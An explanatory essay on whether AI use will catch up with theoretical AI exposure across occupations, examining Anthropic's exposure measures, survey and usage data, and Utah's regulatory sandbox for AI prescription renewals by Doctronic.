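# Whether the use of AI will catch up with what AI could do

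## The gap and the claim that it will close

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write text, produce computer code and answer questions. Much office work consists of tasks like these. Economists have estimated how much of each occupation's work a language model could speed up and how much of that work people already do with one, and the two estimates differ widely. Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Claude's developer, Anthropic, compare them for about 800 American occupations in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). In computer and mathematical occupations, which include programmers, they estimate that a language model could speed up 94% of tasks, while people used Claude for 33%. In office and administrative work, the share it could speed up was 90%, and use was again only a fraction of that.

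"Within reach" here means, roughly, that a model could at least halve the time a task takes. Massenkoff and McCrory measured coverage using records of what people ask Claude to do at work, and gave half weight to tasks in which Claude assists a person rather than finishing the job alone.

Figures like these make it easy to confuse three things: what AI systems do in practice, what existing systems could do if people deployed them wherever they are able, and what future systems may do. A translation agency, for example, might use a language model for first drafts of product manuals. The same model could also draft the agency's invoices and customer letters, but nobody has set that up. A later model might handle whole commissions unaided. The gap is the work that existing systems are able to do but don't do, which here means the invoices and letters, not the unaided commissions. It can widen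 as soon as a developer releases a better model, because existing systems can then do more while practice hasn't yet changed.

For the June 2026 report of its Economic Index, a running study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, and what share they expected it to be able to do in twelve months. Nearly six in ten gave a higher figure for next year. Their estimates for today tended to fall above the recorded use for their occupation and below the theoretical figure, partly because doing a task alone is a harder test than halving the time it takes. The respondents also use AI more than most workers do, and about 30% of them have computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of employed Americans. Still, people who do the work see unused ability in existing systems, though probably less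 than the gap between the theoretical 94% and the recorded 33% would suggest. The IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI*, a note on a December 2025 workshop, similarly distinguishes what the best systems can do from how fast and how widely they spread.

Massenkoff and McCrory count a task as covered once enough work-related use of it shows up in Claude's records, even if most people who do that task never use Claude, so the 33% does not mean that AI is used in a third of the country's computing work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that McCrory co-wrote, therefore separates a task, such as reviewing contracts, from its instances, the individual contracts. It takes the coverage measure averaged over occupations, 14%, as the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects. It then assumes that in mid-2026 AI plays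 a part in 10% of the instances of those tasks. The 10% is a judgement, set below the Census Bureau's count of firms that use AI because those firms use it on few tasks and only some of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives 1.4% of all task instances in the economy.

### The claim of March 2026

Massenkoff and McCrory discuss only briefly why use falls short of what is feasible. Some feasible tasks may be absent from the records because of model limitations. Others may be "slow to diffuse" because of legal constraints, the need for particular software, the need for a person to verify the output, or other hurdles. Their only example is authorising drug refills, which has the top feasibility rating but which they had never seen Claude perform. A chart in the paper shows actual use as a red area inside a much larger blue area for what is feasible. On the paper's page at Anthropic, they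 predict that "the red area will grow to cover the blue" as models improve, adoption spreads and deployment deepens.

They attach no date to this and offer no separate argument for it. Their subject is unemployment and hiring, and the sentence about the chart is almost an aside. Their closest support is a correlation, that 97% of the Claude use they observed falls on tasks the ratings class as feasible. That is decent evidence that the blue area is in the right place, but much weaker evidence that use will spread through the rest of it, since plenty of feasible tasks show no use at all. Computer programmers, at 75% coverage, do at least show that coverage can get high in a single occupation.

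Calling the law "slow" treats a statute as something that only delays a use of AI, but a prohibition that is never repealed does more than delay it. Anyone who describes the law this way has therefore already assumed part of the prediction, namely that the law will give way or that people will find a way around it.

Angelo (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, listed the same barriers and added: "But that's just temporary, they project." Angelo thus attributed to Massenkoff and McCrory a prediction about the barriers, although their prediction was about use. Either could change without the other. Use might grow to cover most feasible tasks with every licensing law intact, if professionals learned to sign off AI work in seconds, or the barriers might fall and firms might carry on as before. Anton Korinek, who led the working paper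 on scenarios, has also used the word "temporary" for a similar list (diffusion lags, implicit knowledge, trust, laws) in slides on the Bank of England's website, but he was describing the jobs left to people once future AI and robots can do any cognitive or physical task.

McCrory's later writing is more cautious than the Fortune paraphrase. In July 2026 he called the abilities of AI "stubbornly jagged", Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. He wrote that Claude did not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's classification, and that complex work still needed people to direct the system and catch its errors. The working paper followed two months later with three scenarios for 2030, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. According to the companion page, Anthropic's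 *What will our economic future look like?*, people still do most knowledge work without AI in the middle scenario.

The March expectation persists, though. Korinek and colleagues model the spread of AI with S-shaped curves, which need upper limits. They set the limit for the tasks AI affects at all cognitive work, and the limit for its use at every instance of those tasks. All three scenarios therefore assume that the gap will eventually close completely. They differ in how far along the curves the economy gets by 2030, and in how much a given amount of AI disrupts workers.

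### Three kinds of barrier

The causes that Massenkoff and McCrory list fall into three kinds. One is legal constraints, which are statutes, licences, approval rules or liability rules that forbid a use of AI, require a human to take part or make the use costly. Courts generally let only a licensed lawyer speak for a client, so a program that could compose the entire argument would still need a lawyer to deliver it. Massenkoff and McCrory, however, count representing clients in court as a task AI can't do, not as one the law restricts, so their estimate of what AI could do may already reflect some legal constraints.

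A model limitation is something an AI system cannot yet do, or cannot do reliably enough. For example, an assistant that reads a receipt in a second but gets one total in twenty wrong is no use for a company's expense claims.

An organisational barrier is anything else that delays use, such as missing links between programs, the effort of checking output, or work that nobody has yet reorganised around AI. For example, a dental practice might want an AI assistant to book its appointments but keep its calendar in an old program that the assistant cannot open.

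The reason for human checking is harder to identify. A person may check a model's output because a statute requires it, because the model makes too many mistakes, or because the firm has always had a second person review such documents and has never asked whether it still needs to. These checks look the same from outside, but a change in the law ends only those that a statute required, and a better model doesn't affect those done out of habit.

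Strictly, model limitations cannot cause a gap between what existing systems can do and what people use them for, because a task that existing systems cannot do is already outside their ability. They can still explain why the red area is smaller than the blue, because the blue area is based on ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up, and some of those ratings may have been too generous. When a limitation eases, systems become able to do tasks that the ratings had already credited to them. Those tasks then become part of the gap between ability and use, and legal constraints and organisational barriers may still keep people from using AI for them.

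### What has to hold for the gap to close

AI use will catch up with what is feasible only if four things are true. The barriers that Massenkoff and McCrory name must be what keeps use below what is feasible. Somebody must be removing those barriers. Use must rise once they are gone. And what is feasible must stay the same in the meantime, or at least grow more slowly than use. Evidence against one of these conditions need not be evidence against the others.

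Some of the gap may come from how it is measured rather than from barriers to using AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*, a news article on the March paper, warned that the theoretical figure might be wrong and pointed out that the usage data cover only Claude. If a bank clerk drafts letters with a rival assistant, that use is missing from the red area. Tasks that appear in the records too rarely to pass the threshold are missing too. Better data would close gaps of this kind without any change in law or technology.

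The March prediction relies on better models, wider adoption and deeper deployment to remove the barriers. Better models would reduce model limitations, and adoption and deployment would presumably reduce organisational barriers. None of these would change a law, although legal constraints come first in the authors' list of things that slow AI's spread. Legislatures and the companies that build AI systems can also add constraints.

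The prediction that use will catch up needs evidence from real cases more than any other part of the claim. Several barriers can block the same task, so removing one may still leave others in place. Full coverage also requires more than adoption. Suppose programmers worked with Claude on every task that a language model alone could speed up, but always as a partner, never handing the task over. Because assisting use counts at half weight, their coverage of those tasks would stop at 50%. The red area can fill the blue only if people delegate most of the work outright, and a rule or habit that keeps a person involved prevents that.

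The ceiling dates from early 2023, when Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues rated tasks by whether a language model could halve the time they took. The model they assumed accepted at most 2,000 words of input and knew no recent facts, though they allowed for additional software on tasks that needed more. Anthropic's June report treats the result as "an upper bound on what is possible", yet it also describes Claude models that operate on their own for hours. Massenkoff and McCrory concede that the ratings could use an update. A blue area redrawn for the systems of 2026 would very likely be larger. Use could therefore fill the old area while the gap between what AI is used for and what it could do stayed the same or grew.

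National averages are a poor test of what limits the use of AI, because in most occupations every barrier shifts a little at once. Fields where one barrier moved and the others stayed roughly in place are a better test. Utah waived its licensing law for prescription renewals, so the licence is unlikely to be what still limits AI there. Some AI has been allowed to diagnose from medical images since 2018, long enough for its use to have spread if permission were the only barrier. Driverless taxis gained permission and capability at different times, which gives a chance to see the effect of each. Customer service requires no licence, so any shortfall there has to come from the models or from the organisations that use them. In software development, model limitations have fallen fastest. Legislatures and AI developers have also imposed new limits, which give a chance to see what happens when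 a barrier rises.

None of these cases is a controlled trial. The states and firms that remove a barrier first are probably the ones keenest to use AI, which biases the cases in favour of the claim. If their use of AI doesn't rise after they remove it, that should be stronger evidence against the claim than a rise would be for it.

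## How the gap is measured and whether it has narrowed

The measures of what AI could do and what it is used for both start from O*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation down into tasks, about 20 on average. One task of data entry workers, for example, is to read source documents and type in what they contain. Economists give every task two numbers, one for whether a language model could speed it up and one for whether people use Claude for it at work, and average each number over the occupation. They assign the two numbers by different rules, which accounts for some of the gap between the averages, even though the averages look directly comparable on a chart.

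### What the theoretical figure counts

The halving test that Eloundou and her colleagues used for the upper figure also requires that the result be no worse. A task gets a rating of 1 if the model alone could pass the test. It gets 0.5 if the saving would also take software built around the model, for instance to retrieve information or process images, and 0 if even that would not be enough. Theoretical exposure, or β, is the average of these ratings over an occupation. In Anthropic's March paper, tasks that take up more of the working day count for more:

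*theoretical exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × rating)*

Once the extra software exists, a task rated 0.5 takes half as long or less, just like a task rated 1. The rating is lower because that software may not exist yet. Missing software is also one of the barriers that Massenkoff and McCrory blame for low use, so the ceiling already excludes part of the use that this barrier prevents.

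The ratings also don't show whether a model could do a task entirely on its own. If a model could halve the time an insurance clerk spends on every task, the clerk's theoretical exposure would be 100%, but the work would still take a person half as many hours as before.

Both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, rated the tasks. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, object that GPT-4 answered from a bare prompt, without evidence about the work or about what AI systems had managed to do. In their own test of a bare prompt, more than a fifth of the labels changed when they changed only the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The human ratings are not obviously better. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, a study of workers in 35 European countries, found that the human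 ratings predict who uses AI slightly less precisely than a newer index based on language models' ratings. Averaging over many tasks largely cancels out random errors in single ratings, but it would not remove a general tendency to overrate, which Mouchel and colleagues think exists.

The figure for computer and mathematical occupations gives some reason to doubt the ratings. For the average to reach 94%, tasks rated 1 must fill at least 88% of working time, because a larger share of lower-rated tasks would pull it down. The ratings therefore imply that an early 2023 language model, used on its own and limited to 2,000 words of input, could have halved the time needed for nearly everything programmers and their colleagues do. That is hard to believe because their work often involves thousands of lines of existing code, though it is more plausible for the systems of 2026.

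### What observed exposure counts

For the lower figure, Massenkoff and McCrory consider only tasks with a rating above 0. The main text gives no number for how much work-related use makes such a task count as covered, and a footnote lists the cut-off among several judgement calls. Use in which Claude only assists counts half, so a task that some people hand over to Claude and others work through with it presumably gets something in between. The last step is again an average by working time:

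*observed exposure = sum over covered tasks of (share of working time × 1 if automated, or × 0.5 if assisted)*

An imaginary accounts clerk with four tasks illustrates the two formulas. The clerk's firm has automated its payment reminders, and the clerk uses an AI assistant to match incoming payments. Nobody at the firm uses AI to summarise contracts, though a language model could.

| Task | Share of time | Rating | Use of AI | Adds to theoretical exposure | Adds to observed exposure |
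|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing payment reminders | 40% | 1 | automated | 40 | 40 |
| Matching payments in the firm's ledger | 30% | 0.5 | assisted | 15 | 15 |
| Summarising contracts | 20% | 1 | none | 20 | 0 |
| Filing paper receipts | 10% | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 75% | 55% |

The 20-point gap seems to come entirely from the contracts, but it is only a rough measure of how much of AI's ability goes unused, because theoretical and observed exposure are on different scales. If the clerk began using AI for the contracts too, but used it only as an assistant on all three feasible tasks, observed exposure would fall to half of 90%, or 45%, even though AI would play a part in more of the work. If the firm instead automated all three tasks, observed exposure would reach 90%, above the theoretical 75%, because the ledger task counts at half in the theoretical figure and in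 full once automated.

This calculation follows the description in the main text. The footnote on judgement calls also includes the question of whether the ratings should enter as 0, 0.5 and 1 "or something else", which suggests that the rating may also scale a task's coverage. In that case, the clerk's observed exposure would be 47.5%. It would be 37.5% if AI assisted with all three tasks, and exactly the theoretical 75% if AI fully automated them.

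Massenkoff and McCrory tried making these choices in many different ways, and occupations ranked in almost the same order each time. That supports using the ranking to compare the jobs of more and less exposed workers, which was their purpose. It is weaker evidence about the size of the gap, because halving every occupation's coverage would not change the order.

The half weight affects the best-known comparison, 94% against 33% in computing. The 33% would mean that covered tasks took up 33% of working time if people had automated all of them, but 66% if people had only used Claude as an assistant. An even mix would put the share at 44%, so 11 of the 61 points between 94% and 33% would reflect how people use Claude rather than whether they use it.

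The programmers' 75% is the highest coverage of any occupation in Anthropic's March paper, ahead of customer service representatives and of data entry workers, at 67%. At the other end, 30% of workers are in occupations with no coverage, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Little of this is unused AI ability, because most of what a lifeguard does, for example, is also excluded from the theoretical figure. Zero coverage means that none of an occupation's tasks passed the threshold, but some people in these jobs may still use AI. Henseke found that 1.5% of European workers in the least exposed fifth of jobs used AI at work in 2024.

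Tasks rated feasible account for 97% of Claude use, with 68% on tasks rated 1 and 29% on tasks rated 0.5. The text of the March paper describes the 97% as a share of tasks, but the chart beside it shows a share of use, which is heavily concentrated in a few tasks. The remaining 3% fell on tasks rated as impossible to speed up, which can never count as covered, however much people use Claude for them. If newer models became good at work that the 2023 raters ruled out, neither the ceiling nor observed exposure would reflect it.

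### What the usage records miss

The records leave out some use of Claude as well as the use of rival assistants. Anthropic sells access to its models through a programming interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, but its data on that business cover only traffic routed directly through Anthropic. An insurer that used Claude through another company's cloud service would presumably be missing. Use through the interface is mostly automated and therefore gets full weight, so the omission could matter more than its volume suggests.

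Other features of the records raise measured coverage. Anthropic classifies what a conversation is about and assigns it to the occupation that normally does such work, but it cannot be sure of the user's job. A shop owner who asks Claude to repair a web page adds to the coverage of web developers. Some of the 75% coverage for programmers may come from people who never employed a programmer and would have left the work undone without Claude.

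The records also depend on when the sample was taken. Each report before the June 2026 report used a seven-day sample. For the June report, Anthropic sampled continuously and found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A task that tax preparers do could therefore pass the threshold in an April sample and fail it in a November one.

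The shares of working time are estimates too. According to Mouchel and colleagues, Massenkoff and McCrory got them by asking a language model. Mouchel and colleagues prefer shares derived from workers' answers to O*NET surveys about how often they do each task. The choice can matter a lot in a job dominated by one or two tasks. If our clerk really spent 20% of the day on reminders and 40% on contracts, theoretical exposure would stay at 75%, but observed exposure would drop from 55% to 35%.

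The June survey of Claude users provides a check that does not rely on usage records. Respondents placed the share of their tasks that AI could do alone in one of five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all", and Anthropic took the midpoint of each band. People in occupations with more recorded use tended to report that AI could do a larger share, but the reported shares are higher than observed exposure. Anthropic attributes this difference to the survey's tilt towards heavy users and to the fact that not everybody does every task listed for their occupation.

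The survey asked respondents what AI could do, not what they had it do. A paralegal may believe that Claude could draft every routine letter in the office and still write most of them without it. The answers therefore don't establish that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for", as Anthropic concludes, and are better read as a second, stricter estimate of what AI could do.

That estimate also depends on who is asked. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. When Anthropic asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of context, and the most experienced were especially likely to mention trust and managing people. Experienced workers may know of difficulties that beginners haven't met yet, or they may be defending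 their own importance. People who delegated more to Claude also thought it could do more, though either could be the cause of the other.

### Counting only the work that succeeds

Observed exposure records that people use Claude for a task, not that Claude does it well. Anthropic (2026) tried to correct for this in *Economic primitives*, the January report of its Economic Index, with a measure it calls effective AI coverage. This is the share of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully:

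*effective coverage = sum over tasks seen in the records of (share of working time × success rate)*

The success rates come from Claude's own judgements of anonymised conversations. On Claude.ai, the chat service, Claude judged about 70% of conversations successful when understanding the request required less than a high-school education, and 66% when it required a college education. Task length made more difference in the programming interface, where success fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. For our clerk, success rates of 70% on the reminders and 66% on the ledger would give an effective coverage of about 48%, compared with an observed exposure of 55%. The new measure does not count assistance at half weight, so it can also be higher than observed exposure for a job in which people mostly work alongside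 Claude.

Occupations rank differently by effective coverage than by the number of tasks covered. Claude's records covered only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them, entering data from source documents, takes up most of their day, and Claude usually succeeds at it. Their effective coverage is therefore among the highest of any occupation. The records covered half of microbiologists' tasks but missed the hands-on laboratory research that takes most of their time. In general, occupations with nearly all their tasks in the records had lower effective coverage than a count of tasks would suggest. Part of the red area in the March chart therefore represents work that people try to do with Claude, often unsuccessfully.

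The success rates probably overstate how well Claude does, because users tend not to bring it tasks they expect it to fail. The model that judges success also has only the transcript, which doesn't show what happened afterwards, such as whether a client sent the analysis back. Radiologists score highly because Claude does well in conversations about interpreting images and writing reports, their two main tasks, but a satisfactory conversation about a scan falls far short of a diagnosis that a hospital would act on. The January measure does show that use can spread to a task well before AI does it reliably, so coverage can rise without an equal rise in work done.

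### Whether the gap has narrowed

A direct test of whether the gap has narrowed would need observed exposure for the same occupations at several dates, calculated by the same rules and compared with the ceiling at each date. Anthropic's reports of January, March and June 2026 contain no such series. The March figures are a single measurement that combines usage from August and November 2025. By June, Anthropic had changed how it samples and classifies conversations, so even a new measurement would not be strictly comparable with the old one.

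The closest evidence of a trend is in Anthropic's January report, where 49% of jobs had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from the 36% Anthropic had found earlier. However, the 49% comes from combining Anthropic's reports. A task that appears in any one sample stays in the combined count, so the count can never fall, and another sample would have added rare tasks even if nobody had changed how they worked. Some of the 13-point rise probably reflects wider use, but the report gives no way to tell how much.

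Non-cumulative figures give less support to the claim that use is filling in the blue area. If it were, the most common tasks should make up a shrinking share of use, but the top ten on Claude.ai accounted for 21% of conversations in January 2025, 23% in August and 24% in November. Among business customers of the programming interface, the top ten's share rose from 28% to 32% between August and November. People may well have taken up new tasks during that year, but use of the old ones grew at least as fast. Office work's share of the interface's traffic rose by three percentage points, to 13% in November.

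Delegation has not risen steadily either. The automated share of conversations on Claude.ai went from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August and back to 45% in November. Anthropic suggests that new features for working with files and remembering earlier conversations may have encouraged collaboration. Because assistance counts at half, the four-point drop from August to November would by itself lower a coverage of 33% by about one point, even if people used Claude for the same tasks.

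The gap also appears in a European survey that Henseke analysed, which is independent of Anthropic, so it isn't an artefact of one company's records. Interviewers questioned about 36,600 workers face to face in 2024, mostly in the first half of the year, and 12% said they used AI such as ChatGPT at work. Henseke ranked jobs by exposure with the same kind of test that Eloundou's group had used, and adoption rose from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth to nearly a quarter in the most exposed. The ratings therefore predict use across many products and countries, but about three in four workers in the most exposed jobs used no AI.

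Exposure explains less of this pattern than it first appears to. Among workers of similar age, sex and origin in the same country, those whose jobs were one standard deviation more exposed were 10.1 percentage points more likely to use AI. The difference fell to 6.6 points when Henseke also compared workers with similar education and computer use, and to 4.9 points when they also had similar employers and industries. Exposure made more difference to AI use among workers who had a degree, did more abstract work or had a say in how their workplace was run, but this did not vary with workplace size. Workers in equally exposed jobs can therefore differ a lot in whether they use AI, even though the same models are available to them. This fits the view that skills and organisation hold back a good deal of feasible use.

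The European survey included this question only once, so it cannot show whether the gap narrowed. It also counts someone who opened ChatGPT once the same as someone who uses it all day. Other surveys that Henseke cites show that use is growing. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of EU firms with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 13.5% to 20%. The share of American workers using generative AI on the job rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026. Massenkoff and McCrory's prediction requires growth like this, but these surveys measure only how much AI is used, and the gap also depends on what AI could do.

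### A ceiling that moves

It is harder to establish whether the upper figure has moved, because somebody has to rate the tasks again. Dominski and Lee (2025) used newer models, including ChatGPT 4o, to assess tasks for an exposure score meant to change as AI improves. Mouchel and colleagues redid the ratings for all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in O*NET. They kept the test of whether AI could halve the time a task takes at equal quality, but applied it to a 2026 AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software, rather than to a language model alone. A model rated the tasks twice, first without added information and then with relevant extracts from 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts, along with survey data on working conditions in each occupation.

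The new estimates of theoretical exposure depended on whether the raters had the evidence. Without it, the ratings stayed far above recorded use and in some industries rose above those of 2023. With it, theoretical exposure fell in most fields, including computing. Some tasks that had needed special software in the 2023 ratings now counted as feasible for the agent alone, which pushes exposure up, but many more tasks than in 2023 counted as not feasible at all. Mouchel and colleagues argue that the earlier raters had imagined savings that do not exist because they had nothing to check their guesses against. They don't take the lower ratings to mean that AI has become weaker.

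Mouchel and colleagues have some support for this. Five people who saw only the labels judged 200 cases where the two rounds disagreed, and they preferred the evidence-based label in 70% of them. However, all five had co-written the paper or belonged to its authors' research group, and they often disagreed with one another. The evidence also made the labels far more stable. It raised their correlation with Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure by 3.5% to 9.2%, depending on the model, which Mouchel and colleagues count in favour of their method.

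That last point is as much a weakness as a strength for measuring the gap, because a ceiling is supposed to show what AI could do whether or not anyone uses it. News articles report mostly on deployments, so a task that AI could do but no firm has tried rarely appears in them, and a model that relies on such articles may well rate it as not feasible. The new definition of "not feasible" also includes tasks that require a regulated sign-off in person, which is a legal constraint rather than a limit of the system. The estimate of ability therefore includes some barriers to use, which makes the gap look smaller without any new use of AI. The true ceiling for 2026 probably lies somewhere in the wide range between the two rounds' estimates.

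Whether the gap has narrowed depends on which ratings of theoretical exposure are used. Suppose that a year later the accounts clerk has started to summarise contracts with an AI assistant, which raises observed exposure from 55% to 65%. Against the old ratings, the gap has halved from 20 points to 10. Suppose also that new AI agents can open the firm's ledger without special software. A new rating would then move the ledger task from 0.5 to 1 and raise theoretical exposure from 75% to 90%, so the gap would have grown from 20 points to 25.

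In the economy at large, the gap between AI use and the fixed 2023 ratings of what AI could do has very probably narrowed, because every survey that asked more than once found more people or firms using AI. None of these studies establishes whether use is also catching up with what current systems can do. That gap could well be widening, even with use at record levels, because the length of task that AI systems can complete has grown quickly since 2023.

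## Prescription renewals in Utah, where the state waived its licensing law

On 6 January 2026, Utah announced that it would let an AI system renew prescriptions. Two months later, Massenkoff and McCrory used the same task, authorising drug refills, as their example of work that AI could do but that they had never seen Claude do. Utah is a useful test because the state had waived the law that reserves this task for licensed clinicians. If the law was holding back use, AI should by now be renewing many prescriptions there with little human help.

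The system belongs to Doctronic, which already offered free health information by chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called it the first AI to "legally prescribe routine refills". Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described the programme as working without physician involvement. But in October 2026 a doctor had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to the Hungarian news article *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026).

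### What the state set aside

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and told it to run a regulatory sandbox, in which a government suspends specific rules for a supervised trial. The office does this through regulatory mitigation agreements, which under the *Utah Code* let a company deploy AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with that use". The agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

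The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, leaves the law in place but commits the division not to enforce certain provisions against Doctronic for 12 months. The main one is the ban on practising a licensed profession without a licence. The division also relaxed some rules on remote medical care (telehealth) and promised not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the system had authorised.

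In return, Doctronic must tell users that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. It may not sell their data, and it may renew only the drugs on an agreed list. Every month it reports how many requests the system accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and any complaints or harm it knows of. The office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the waiver covers only enforcement by the state. Patients can still sue, and health privacy law applies in full. The office also says that the licensing standards for the professionals involved are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the promise not to discipline the named prescriber.

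Utah cannot waive federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, and that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. Becker's Hospital Review reported that in January the agency had called the matter outside its purview. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thought the agency might leave the question to the states or might later demand compliance. Doctronic therefore depends on the FDA not intervening as well as on Utah's waiver.

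### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a woman in rural Utah has taken lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, for years, and her prescription has run out. She opens Doctronic's website, creates a free account, and confirms her identity and that she is in Utah. Then she photographs the label on her pill bottle. The software reads the label, checks that the name is hers, and looks her up in Surescripts, a network that records the prescriptions patients have filled. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

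If the records agree, the system asks what she takes the drug for, whether it works and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests she should have had. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to change her dose or start her on a new drug, and she can ask for a doctor at any point.

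The renewal arrives at her pharmacy labeled as AI-generated, with a doctor's name on it. A pharmacist who has doubts can send it back to Doctronic's doctors. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that her own doctor gets no alert, although the renewal enters her Surescripts history. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal in January, a fee it described as temporary. After a limited number of renewals, she has to see a clinician in person or by video.

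The list in the signed agreement has 192 entries. It includes common drugs for high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, depression and asthma, along with contraceptives, blood thinners and a few low-risk products such as vitamin E. It excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and controlled substances, which are drugs under special legal restrictions because people may abuse them.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. In phase one, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the system sends renewals directly and a doctor reads every one afterwards. In phase three, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month. As signed, phase one covered the first 250 patients and phase two the next 1,000.

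The office has since made it harder to move from phase one to phase two. Each group of drugs now moves separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval. The published list sorts the drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list has left phase one, and a class with few users, such as eye drops, could stay there long after the blood pressure drugs have moved to phase two.

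### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget reported that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors then reviewed the recommendations, and two figures for how often they agreed, 91% and 97%, have circulated since.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first doctor to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. In the remaining cases, that doctor asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. The 97% is the share of recommendations that either doctor considered appropriate given the information the system had gathered. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations justified and 31% overly cautious. Out of 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows.

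| System's decision | Doctors' view | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second would have renewed | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor would have renewed yet | 2 |
| Escalate | Escalation justified | 19 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 9 |

The 91% is the better measure of agreement. Second doctors saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the system, so their opinions could raise the figure but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the 66 approvals, they might have objected to some of them.

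All the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, which has an interest in leaving phase one. The state has started an independent review, but Fierce Healthcare reported no findings from it. The only outside test with a known result is a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the testers found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

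A request for more information is also much less serious than a finding that the renewal would have hurt someone. Doctronic graded the disagreements in its early reports as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst, and after about three months nobody had reported a serious incident to the state. This is reassuring about the pilot as it runs now, but it is weak evidence about how the system would do alone, because a doctor reviewed every recommendation before it reached the patient and could stop the dangerous ones.

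The sample was also small, according to Fierce Healthcare, which gave no count. Even the 250 prescriptions that each group must now complete are too few to rule out rare but serious mistakes. If none of the 250 contained one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. The service is meant to process renewals by the thousand, and that rate would mean up to about 12 serious mistakes in each thousand.

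There was little other evidence from before the launch. Doctronic told Utah that, in a study by its own staff, its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. But urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether an existing condition has changed. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an opinion article from March, called the prior evidence limited and criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation. The state later did its own review, which at least partly meets that criticism.

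Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where it had been too cautious. Approving all nine such cases in the table would raise the share of requests that needed no doctor from 72% to 81%. But the system also escalated 19 other cases that doctors thought it was right to escalate, so it evidently doesn't distinguish well between the two groups. A looser setting would probably approve some of the 19 as well.

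### The licensing board's objections

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the service had gone live. Its chair, Alan Smith, heard about it from the news, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian summary of the Associated Press report. In a letter of 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately.

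The board argued that every refill is a clinical decision because the doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or check that the drug still works. It warned that a patient who keeps refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians similarly said that a refill request can help a doctor notice that a condition has got worse. Doctronic, however, had told the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or work through a standard set of questions.

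Both descriptions are probably accurate for some patients, and the difference matters for the 2023 rating as well as the waiver. The raters were right to call renewals feasible if a renewal is mostly a checklist, but if its value lies in what a doctor notices while doing it, a system that completes the checklist has done only part of the task. Even if the rating was correct, it meant only that AI could save a doctor time on renewals, not that it could authorise them alone.

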